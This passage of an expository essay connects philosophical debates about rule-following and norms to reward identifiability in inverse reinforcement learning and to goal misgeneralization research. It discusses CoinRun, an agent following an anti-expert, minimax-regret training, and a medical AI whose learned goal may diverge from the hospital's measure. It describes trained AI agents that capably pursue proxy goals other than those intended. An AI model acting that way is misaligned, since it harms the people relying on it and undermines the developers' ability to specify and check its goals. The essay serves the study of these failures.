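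Lauer answers that nobody could see the norms from where she is looking. She has to stop observing and start interpreting, which means using her own norms to judge which of Tom's and Nadia's attitudes are correct. He compares her earlier position to a diving platform in the middle of a pool. From the platform she can see the pool's shape and the swimmers' patterns, but she can't swim up there. He also points out that a visitor from outer space would see our conversations just as she sees theirs, and would be missing something if he decided that we were playing an elaborate but meaningless game.

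Most of us will agree that he would have missed something. But this helps against Laurier only if we assume that our own words have meaning, and the sceptic's question was what that consists in. Another problem is that each interpreter judges the guard by her own norms. If two interpreters go to the hut, one from a village that insists on oak leaves and one from a village where anything green will do, they will reach opposite verdicts when the first villager arrives with a fern. Lauer explains well how a norm looks to a participant in a practice. He says less about what makes one participant right when two disagree, and on Brandom's principles there may be nothing more to say than that each will go on treating the other as wrong.

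### Doing without implicit norms

Reinikainen began his dissertation as a supporter of Brandom but came to think that norms implicit in practice "had to be completely abandoned". He credits the change mostly to the social theorist Stephen Turner.

Turner questions the idea that people who share a practice have acquired the same rule. In everyday life, we test whether someone has learned a rule by watching what she does and listening to what she says. Turner points out that two people can pass these tests without following the same rule. The guard and the villager passed each other's tests all summer. We can observe that each person has habits, which she got from her own experience, and that these habits are alike enough for most purposes. It is hard to see what a hidden rule behind them would add to the explanation.

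Reinikainen's own complaint is that Brandom never argues directly for implicit norms. Brandom shows that norms can't all be explicit rules and that they can't be regularities. He assumes that there are norms, and concludes that some of them must be implicit in practice. Someone who finds implicit norms mysterious can instead deny that they exist and conclude that there are no norms of the kind Brandom had in mind. Reinikainen is willing to do so. He writes that normativity isn't sacred to a naturalist, someone who wants to explain people in the same terms as the rest of nature.

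He does not think words are therefore meaningless. He turns to a different theory of Kripke's, on which a word like "gold" refers to the metal because a chain of uses leads back to samples of it. He also gives up the assumption that a word's meaning settles every future case. Brandom himself, in a later work that Reinikainen quotes, describes a community that at first names only people and then starts naming rivers. It used to make sense to ask who the mother of a named thing was, but now it often doesn't. The old use of names neither required this change nor ruled it out.

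That is plausible for names, and perhaps for "water" in a restaurant, but much less so for arithmetic. There are no samples of addition for a chain of uses to lead back to, and Reinikainen claims only that his theory explains how *some* words get their meanings. If the meaning of "+" did not cover 68 + 57 before the woman did the sum, then 125 was not yet the answer that her past meaning required. We can still say that she should answer 125, because a builder who counts nails in any other way will run short. That gives her a reason to add, but it doesn't explain what makes 125, and not 5, the result of doing what she used to call adding.

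### Can explanation stop at the practice?

McDowell thinks that Wright and the sceptic share a mistake. Both suppose that, at the most basic level, there are only people who make noises and have dispositions to make more of them, so meaning must be either constructed from this or given up. He argues that if this were the basic level, agreement would not help, because many people making the same noise would mean no more by it than one person making it alone.

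McDowell thinks explanations of meaning end at ordinary practices such as following a signpost. A walker who has learned to use signposts sees one and turns left. He doesn't interpret the sign, so there is no regress of interpretations, but his turning left isn't a bare reflex either. He is following a signpost, and that description already includes the possibility of getting it wrong. Similarly, an English speaker who hears "It's raining" ordinarily hears someone say that it is raining, rather than a noise whose meaning she has to work out. Beneath such practices, McDowell says, there are only facts that have nothing to do with meaning. He therefore has little sympathy with Brandom's attempt to build up meaning from scorekeeping. Lauer quotes McDowell's objection that a practice could have all of that structure and still be "just a game".

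McDowell's account describes well what following a rule is like for people who can do it. He may also be right that nobody will ever explain meaning without using normative terms. But everyone who can follow a signpost was once a baby who couldn't, and at some point their training was complete. Teachers routinely ask whether a particular pupil has reached that point. Wittgenstein's pupil had the usual training and wrote 1004 after 1000. McDowell can say that the pupil hadn't grasped "+2", but he has no other way to describe what the pupil lacked at 998, when he was still writing what everybody else would write.

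Ginsborg tries to say a little more than this without appealing only to dispositions. The speaker is disposed to go on in a certain way, and when she does, she takes her response to be appropriate to what came before. This sense of appropriateness is primitive. The speaker doesn't base it on a rule, and it doesn't guide her or give her a reason. Without it, her response would be like that of a parrot trained to say "red" when it sees red things.

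Reinikainen asks how anyone knows that the parrot has no such feeling. The parrot presumably has *some* experience when it says "red", and Ginsborg doesn't explain why that experience is of the wrong kind. He also describes someone who overhears the word "diaphanous", guesses that it means transparent, and tries out "That glass is diaphanous" on people who ought to know the word. The speaker has no sense that the word is appropriate, which is why he watches their faces, but he seems to have said something about the glass. Ginsborg can reply that a speaker only has to be *capable* of this sense of appropriateness, in which case the example does little to weaken her account.

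A harder question for Ginsborg is what the sense of appropriateness contributes. Wittgenstein's pupil has it too, so it can't be what makes an answer right. Ginsborg relies on a speaker's dispositions to determine which function the speaker means. She refers readers to Blackburn and Wright for an answer to the finitude problem but, as Reinikainen observes, doesn't address the objections to Blackburn's answer. She does explain why the pupil protests when the teacher corrects him. Unlike a machine that has produced the wrong number, he thinks he ought to write 1004.

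## How many reward functions fit the same behaviour?

Engineers often have only a record of what someone did and want to infer the goal from it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, they look for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system is maximising.

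Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an application that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists used a similar method to study car taxes in Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with so little variation that past sales can't show what buyers would do under a lower tax. They inferred buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then calculated what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. Predicting behaviour under a new tax requires more than a reward function that fits the old choices.

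It is too easy to find a reward function that fits past behaviour. If a reward function gives zero for everything, every policy earns the same total, so all policies are optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, the zero reward is therefore always a possible solution. It fits a woman who drives to work every morning, and it would fit equally well if she drove somewhere else. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another such solution, which rewards the agent for whatever it in fact does and gives nothing for anything else. To choose among such solutions, Ng and Russell added a criterion that favours rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

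*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the zero reward makes the problem look worse than it is. Many researchers assume that agents are noisy, meaning that they take better actions more often than worse ones. In the usual model, an action worth two units more than another is about seven times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4). If every action had the same reward, such an agent would choose at random. The woman doesn't drive at random, so if she is a noisy agent, the zero reward doesn't fit her behaviour, though some less obvious reward functions still do.

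### Three rooms

Suppose an agent starts in room A. It can move from A to B and from B to C, where the task ends, or it can wait in A or B. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching C and nothing for anything else. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. If the agent goes straight to C, its discounted total is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that adding the same number to every reward is safe only if something fixes or controls how long an episode lasts. If every step in the three rooms gives an extra reward of 1, going straight to C earns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Waiting in A for ever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent does best never to finish.

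A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. It uses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state and assigns 0 to final states. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in s′, the shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping always leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a result that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extend in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let Φ(B) = 5 and let Φ be 0 in the other two rooms:

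| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Waiting in A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Waiting in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |

The total for going straight from A to C is now 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, as before. Waiting one step in A first still reduces this to 0.81.

Leaving B at once is still the agent's best choice. The penalty for leaving is 4, and the penalty for waiting is 0.5 per step, with future penalties discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Waiting in B for ever therefore gives a total penalty of 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5, and waiting once before leaving gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1.

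The agent gains a room's discounted potential on entering and loses the same discounted amount on leaving. Shaping therefore changes the total for any course of action only by the potential of the room where the agent starts. From B, the original totals for leaving at once, waiting once and waiting forever are 1, 0.9 and 0, and shaping lowers each by 5. If engineers added a reward of 4.5 for entering B but deducted nothing for leaving, an agent that could walk back to A would do best to go back and forth forever.

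This agent's behaviour fits two different descriptions. Someone who saw only the shaped rewards would probably say that it loves B and dreads C, while someone who saw the original rewards would say that it wants to get to C and doesn't care about B.

### One free number for every state

Since Φ(B) could have been any number, infinitely many reward functions fit. Cao and colleagues describe the whole set for noisy agents. Suppose there are 1,000 states with four possible actions in each, so that a reward function consists of 4,000 numbers. An observer can learn how often the agent takes each action in each state. The four frequencies in a state add up to 1, so only three of them are independent. The observer therefore has 3,000 independent numbers, which leaves 1,000 free in the reward function, one for each state.

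The free numbers are the *values* of the states, meaning how much the agent can expect to earn from each state onwards. If π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, and λ measures how noisy it is, then any choice of values v fits the policy together with exactly one reward function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that a may lead to)

No other reward function fits. An agent may favour an action because it brings a high reward now or because it leads to high rewards later, and we can't tell which from how often the agent chooses each action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as the angles of a robot's arm, and adds that rewards can be anything in situations the agent never encounters.

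The reward functions in Cao's family are harder to tell apart than plus and quus. Plus and quus give different answers to 68 + 57, so a speaker's answer to that sum can be evidence for one of them. The reward functions in Cao's family all imply the same policy, even in states the agent hasn't yet reached, so watching it for longer in the same environment doesn't help. But the family has a definite structure, and an observer who knows that structure can ask whether the differences between the reward functions matter.

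### A father who loses at chess

So far we have assumed that the agent is rational, apart from some noise. Without that assumption, a father who loses to his daughter at chess every Sunday may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at losing, or move his pieces by habit and not care who wins.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a pair, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is a function from rewards to policies, and it includes all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees at most the policy p(R), and many pairs produce the same one. Say that in a certain position the father could take his daughter's queen, but he moves his king. Here are three pairs that fit:

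| Pair | What the planner does | Reward for moving the king | Reward for taking the queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Moves the king whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

Each pair extends to every position on the board. The rational father gets 1 for whatever move he makes and 0 for any other. The anti-rational father gets −1 for that move instead, and the indifferent father has a planner that contains his whole policy and ignores the reward. More generally, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that maps that reward function to that policy.

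Watching the father in new surroundings doesn't settle which goal he is pursuing, because an observer can describe whatever he does at draughts or cards as pursuing one goal successfully or another badly. Smith's habit of forgetting to carry raised the same difficulty.

This matters to anyone who builds a program to help the player. The program could suggest good moves, suggest bad ones, or leave him alone. A policy's regret on a reward function is how far it falls short of the best possible result. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the program follows, its regret on some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have on any reward function. So if no reward function has been ruled out, no policy can guarantee a smaller regret.

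### Why the simplest pair is no help

All three pairs in the table may seem silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. As an illustration, suppose that the shortest program for the father's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and that each of a few routine conversions adds at most 100 bits.

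1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can get the policy by applying one to the other. This is a routine conversion, so no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits, or there would be a shorter program for the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can get each of the three silly pairs by another routine conversion, such as "pay 1 for what the policy does and 0 for anything else". So each of them takes at most 1,000,100 bits.
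3. The silly pairs are therefore within 200 bits of the shortest pair there could be.

A sensible pair is probably longer. It would represent the father as wanting to win and would have to specify exactly which threats he overlooks, how much worse he gets when he is tired, and so on. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from research on anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. The last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they offered for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a shopper has to specify the size of this effect. The policy alone doesn't contain that information, because it doesn't show how much of the shopper's offer is bias and how much is taste.

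This last step is a conjecture with mostly informal support. People from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and even one person's judgement varies between occasions. This suggests that a sensible pair contains many choices that nobody could infer from the policy. A critic could also object that program length depends on the programming language. In a language invented for the purpose, the sensible pair could have a name one symbol long. Armstrong and Mindermann can exclude such languages only as unreasonable, meaning that the routine conversions aren't short in them.

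But they have another argument that doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible pair, and also reverse the planner so that it treats every reward as its opposite, the two changes cancel out and the policy stays the same. The new pair represents the father as wanting to lose and consistently acting against that wish, yet it is only a few bits longer than the sensible one. So even if simplicity led an observer to roughly the right complexity, it would give almost no reason to prefer the father's real wishes to their exact opposite.

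People nevertheless often agree when they judge one another's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and that they didn't get these from observation alone. For example, an observer might assume that a chess player who groans when he loses his queen didn't want to lose it. The assumption is surely reasonable, but it goes beyond the observed behaviour. Lauer's interpreter similarly has to bring norms of her own.

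### The same agent in different surroundings

Most work on identifying rewards sets this problem aside by assuming a particular planner. Under that assumption, Skalse and colleagues judge the ambiguity by what the reward function will be used for. It is harmless if every reward that fits the data would lead to the same result in that use. For example, an engineer who wants a robot to walk through the same three rooms can give it either R or R′, and it will go straight to C.

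The difference matters if the robot is less patient. Suppose γ falls to 0.5 and the engineer leaves the rewards as they are. Under R, going from B to C still earns 1 and waiting earns nothing. Under R′, leaving B loses 4 at once, but waiting there for ever now loses only 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, a total of 1, so the robot with R′ walks into B and stays there.

The same fact lets an observer tell the two rewards apart if she can watch the original agent at both levels of patience and see whether it stops in B. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for noisy agents. An observer who sees the policies of two agents with the same reward but different discount rates, or in different environments, can recover the reward up to an added constant, provided the two situations differ enough that any other change to the reward would alter the policy in at least one of them. *Identifiability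 and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition that is both necessary and sufficient for recovering the reward in this way. It also shows that data from several experts can sometimes be enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment even when the data don't determine the reward.

An observer who can choose the environments can rule out still more reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an ambiguity *representational* if it concerns only the scale of the rewards or an added constant, and *experimental* if new environments could remove it. They regard the first kind as superficial. They describe a procedure for removing the second kind in which the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

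These results are encouraging, but they depend on knowing that the reward stayed the same while something else changed. The economists who studied Danish car buyers observed them under only one tax regime. To use two discount rates, an observer would normally need two people with different levels of patience, and would have to assume that they want the same things. She would also need to know how patient each person is and how noisy each person's choices are. The noise matters because an agent with double the rewards and double the noise behaves exactly like the original.

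### Doors that stick and toys that miss

A change in what actions lead to is riskier than a change in patience. Suppose the engineer stores the learned rewards as a list that gives each action a fixed reward, regardless of where it leads. On the list made from R′, trying the door from B to C has a reward of −4 and waiting in B has a reward of −0.5. In a new building the door sticks and opens on only one try in ten. If the robot keeps trying, its total discounted reward is about −21, so it waits for ever instead, for a total of −5. On the list made from R, each try has a reward of 1, and the robot keeps trying.

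If the engineer stores the rewards by where each step ends, the difference disappears. A failed try leaves the robot in B, so the penalty is only 0.5, and trying until the door opens brings a total penalty of about 4.5, less than 5. Potential shaping is harmless under any change of this kind, as long as the reward for each step depends on where it ended.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of a reward learned in one environment in another, as when drivers on a test track provide examples for a car that will drive in a city. The paper assigns a reward to each combination of state and action. Many such rewards fit the drivers' behaviour equally well, so it chooses one by a *normalisation*, for instance by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Researchers need some such convention to get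 a definite answer, just as they need a zero point, such as sea level, to give every hill a height. But the choice of zero doesn't change the hills, whereas the robot's behaviour at the sticking door depends on which list the engineer used.

Storing rewards by outcome creates a different ambiguity. Imagine a robot learning to tidy by watching a mother who tosses toys at the box from across the room. Half of her tosses go in. She could carry each toy instead, which is worth 0.5 to her after allowing for the walk. Two reward functions that would explain her tossing are:

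- 2 for a toy that goes in and 0 for a miss, an average of 1 per toss
- 5 for a toy that goes in and −3 for a miss, also an average of 1 per toss

Both averages are better than 0.5, so the robot tosses the toys under either reward, and watching it in this room can't show which reward it has. In the family's playroom the box is a little further away, and only 40 per cent of tosses go in. The first reward now gives an average of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is still better than 0.5, so the robot tosses. The second gives 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2, which is worse, so it carries the toys. Neither reward is strange, since the first represents a mother who doesn't mind picking things up off the floor and the second represents one who does.

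Skalse and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how wrong this can go. If an action leads to different outcomes in the new environment than in the old one, then for any average reward one picks, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The theorem applies to rewards that depend on outcomes, and it allows very contrived ones, so an engineer with good reasons to exclude those may be in a better position. The example of the two mothers shows that excluding contrived rewards isn't always enough.

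### Better evidence than behaviour

Asking people to compare behaviours can reveal more about their reward function than watching them behave. Skalse and colleagues consider a rater who chooses the better of two short clips, over many pairs. If she never makes a mistake, her choices reveal little more than the order in which she ranks the clips. A rater who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more, because how often she prefers one clip to another indicates how much their rewards differ. Under the usual model, the difference is about 4.6 units if she prefers one clip 99 times out of 100, and about 0.4 if she prefers it 60 times out of 100. Unlimited comparisons of this sort determine the reward for every step that can happen in that environment. But this result depends heavily on the model of her mistakes. If she sometimes chooses at random out of boredom, the inferred differences will be too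 small.

Preferences are also harder to infer when people are still learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries films of every sort before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. If an observer knows only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, he can learn which choice is best for her, but there is no general method for learning how much better it is than the others. If she chooses in the noisy way described earlier, and her estimates of her own tastes gradually become accurate, he can infer the strength of her preferences from how often she makes each choice, again up to a constant.

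Many researchers no longer try to recover the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only to recover a reward that approximately preserves how agents respond to one another. Even that can be impossible to recover if the observer sees the agents follow just one fixed pair of policies.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

An observer who knows exactly what an agent is trying to achieve may still be unable to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise the number of patients who recover. It has correctly learned how often patients recover under each treatment and how recovery correlates with blood pressure. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

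Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that match everything the AI has seen. In the first, 80 per cent of the new patients recover with treatment 1 and 20 per cent with treatment 0. In the second, 40 per cent recover with treatment 1 and 80 per cent with treatment 0. An AI that relies on the first model will prescribe treatment 1 and one that relies on the second will prescribe treatment 0, although both have the same goal and have behaved identically so far.

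Their theorems state exactly when behaviour in one environment is enough to rule out some decision in another. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities, as it did for rewards. But if the AI learns that certain features of its surroundings have changed but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision, no matter how much earlier behaviour she has seen.

All of this assumes that the AI is pursuing the outcome the hospital measures. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has acquired its own goal, one merely correlated with that outcome. In the original case, an observer can be sure that the AI doesn't rate treatment 1 more than 40 percentage points below treatment 0 for the new patients. If the AI's goal instead agrees with the hospital's measure for at least 90 per cent of the patients whom the measure counts as healthy, the gap could be as large as 64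 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the goal relates to the measure, the gap could be anything up to 100 points.

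## What goal does a system acquire when training cannot tell two apart?

Someone who watches an agent from outside has to infer its reward function from its behaviour. Engineers who train an agent write the reward function themselves, but they still may not know what the agent is trying to do, because the function scores only what the agent does in training. If two goals call for the same actions there, an agent that acts on either one earns the same reward, and training may produce the one the engineers didn't want.

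*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. It defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. The tidying robot that carries toys to the door in the family's playroom is an example.

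Goal misgeneralization is different from a badly chosen reward, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the engineers had given a point for every toy beside the door. A robot that heaped the toys there in the family's playroom would earn a perfect score, and the fault would lie in the reward function. In goal misgeneralization, the reward function is right in every training case, and the robot scores badly by it in the new playroom. Langosco and colleagues use this difference in score to tell the two failures apart. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can occur in one system, if engineers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly.

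A robot that bumps into walls in unfamiliar rooms has a different problem, because it has lost its skills. To recognise this case, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent is heading for some goal on a list, and the other is that it has a fixed response to whatever is in front of it. They tried this on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid, where any accessible square could be the goal. The method gave paths to the goal's former location a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, and paths that began with random wandering a probability of about 7 per cent. It needs a list of candidate goals, and they admit that a useful list is hard to draw up for anything much larger than a grid.

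### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen before. A program generates the levels, but the character always starts at the far left, the coin is always at the far right, and the only reward is for getting the coin. The rewards therefore fit "get to the right-hand end" just as well as "get the coin", which most people would say is the goal of the game.

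Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere the character could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A baseline agent, used to measure how often the coin turns up on the way, got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference of 3.63 points may reflect only the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and would run straight past it.

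When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. Placing it randomly in more levels raised the likelihood further.

They also tried to find out what the agent was pursuing instead. In training, the coin lay next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall or just to move right. They ran the agent on levels where it could pass through the end wall. It reached that wall 114 times and each time went through and kept moving right.

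Another part of the network had learned something different. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward is still to come and is used to improve the actor. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and over 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the agent ran through the permeable wall, the predictions peaked just before it reached the wall. So the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, although both came from the same training run with the same reward. This fits Brandom's claim that there is no such thing as *the* regularity that reinforcement reinforces.

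Everyone agrees that the agent in CoinRun should have gone for the coin, but another of the experiments is harder to judge. The experimenters trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization *if* the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. Every reward in training was for finding something both yellow and a line, so the rewards don't show whether the agent made a mistake. That depends on what the engineers wanted, and they may never have considered the question.

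### A guide who is always wrong

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that kept pursuing its goal after that goal had stopped earning reward, even though it had the information to notice this.

The agent moves around a three-dimensional world that contains coloured spheres. It gets a reward for visiting them in the right order, which changes from one episode to the next, and a penalty for each sphere it visits out of order. During training, another character often visits the spheres in the right order. The agent learns to follow this expert, and to remember the route if the expert disappears, although following earns no reward in itself.

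The experimenters then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always followed a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle, collected one penalty after another, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could observe its past rewards, so in principle it could have worked out that the route was wrong and started to explore. But in training, a low reward had changed the agent's weights, whereas in the test it was only one more number in the agent's input. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which did much less harm.

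Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. They therefore do not claim that the agent wanted to follow its partner. Their definition also requires that the system be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting, which excludes failures caused by a lack of skill.

*Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that many of its examples were designed to display the failure, so they show that it can happen but reveal little about how often it does. The anti-expert example is better evidence than most because the agent came from an earlier project with a different purpose, though the experimenters still had to think of replacing the agent's expert guide with an anti-expert.

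### Why an average hides rare disagreements

In CoinRun, separating the coin from the end of the level in 2 per cent of training levels was enough to make the agent favour the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the cases that distinguish two goals are rarer than that. It defines a proxy goal as a reward function that rewards much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones.

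Their main example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. They sort mazes, or levels, as follows:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible result on the true goal by more than a chosen amount, C.

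A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because a mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner loses no reward. No amount of training in such mazes gives a signal against the proxy goal of reaching the corner.

The standard training method maximizes average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose there are 10,000 mazes, the cheese is in the corner in all but 50 of them, and reaching the cheese earns 1 point. A mouse that always goes for the cheese averages 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never meets the cheese on its way, earns 1 in 9,950 mazes and 0 in the other 50, so it averages 0.995. Real training never finds an exactly optimal policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it could produce either mouse.

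The difference matters once the mixture of mazes changes. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 per cent of mazes after training, the corner-seeking mouse will average only 0.1.

The paper's first theorem states this generally. Rewards are scaled so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1. Here α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, β is their share in deployment, and ε is the shortfall at which training may stop. If α is no greater than ε, then some policy that training would accept is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best result on the true goal. The theorem shows only that a nearly optimal average doesn't exclude this policy. Whether training finds it depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training method.

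### Training against the worst case

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the policy to minimize its worst-case regret. Regret in a level is how far the policy falls short of the best possible result. During training, an adversary looks for the mixture of levels in which the current policy has the most regret. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary can choose a mixture containing only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's regret is then 1, however rare those mazes were in the original mixture.

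They prove that goal misgeneralization can't survive this kind of training if it works as intended. For an agent that can see the whole maze, the reasoning is short:

1. One policy could do as well as possible in every level, because the agent can see which level it is in. Its regret would be zero everywhere.
2. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
3. If training gets within ε of this, the resulting policy has a regret of at most ε even in the worst mixture of levels.
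4. The mixture it meets after training can't be worse than the worst mixture, so its regret there is also at most ε.

For an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, no policy may be able to do this well, and the guarantee is weaker.

It matters that the adversary maximizes regret rather than just looking for levels with low rewards. An adversary that only looked for low rewards could wall off the cheese so that no mouse could reach it. Every policy would get zero, and the mouse would learn nothing about cheese or corners. Regret in such a maze is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by building it.

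The engineers don't have to know what the proxy goal is, which is an advantage because nobody can list all the proxies in advance. But once the adversary has found levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, the engineers have to be able to train the system on them with the correct reward. The theorem covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. It also wouldn't help with the yellow gem until somebody had decided whether to reward reaching the gem or the red line.

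The experiments compared this approach with ordinary training in three small grid-worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in training and plentiful in the test, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time gathering keys it didn't need. The share of training levels that distinguished the two goals ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison.

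Ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization in the corner mazes and with the keys until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished between the two goals. With the dish, about 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

Real adversaries are weaker than the one in the theorem. One used in the experiments stored high-regret levels and reused them during training, but it could store only levels that the original mixture had already produced. Another also made small random changes to its levels. In the corner mazes, when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing, every adversary prevented the goal misgeneralization that occurred under ordinary training. When the share was low enough, the adversaries found too few distinguishing levels, and the mouse pursued the proxy.

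An adversary also has to estimate regret, which depends on how well the best policy would do. The more realistic version used the highest reward that the mouse had ever earned in a level as the best possible reward. Suppose a mouse could open three chests in some level but has never opened more than one, because it spends its time collecting keys. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0 but the true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, so the adversary discards the kind of level that the mouse most needs to train on. In the keys and chests world, the level-changing adversary with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

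When the experimenters instead used a separate program to give the method the exact best result, it succeeded in all three worlds even with 1 distinguishing level in 100,000. In the main experiments, the method's changes could never turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such changes, the method could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. These findings are encouraging, but nobody has a program that computes the best possible result for most tasks outside a grid.

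### Different motivations, equal reward

In these experiments, the reward was correct and the intended goal was among the tied goals. Engineers training a large language model often can't be sure of either. In December 2025, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the *behavioural selection model* to predict which motivations such a system may acquire.

The model starts from *cognitive patterns*, computations inside a system that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern, and so gives it more influence, when the actions it favours lead to reward. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. Calling a pattern a motivation in this sense only helps to predict what the system will do, and doesn't imply that the network contains a separate part for wanting things.

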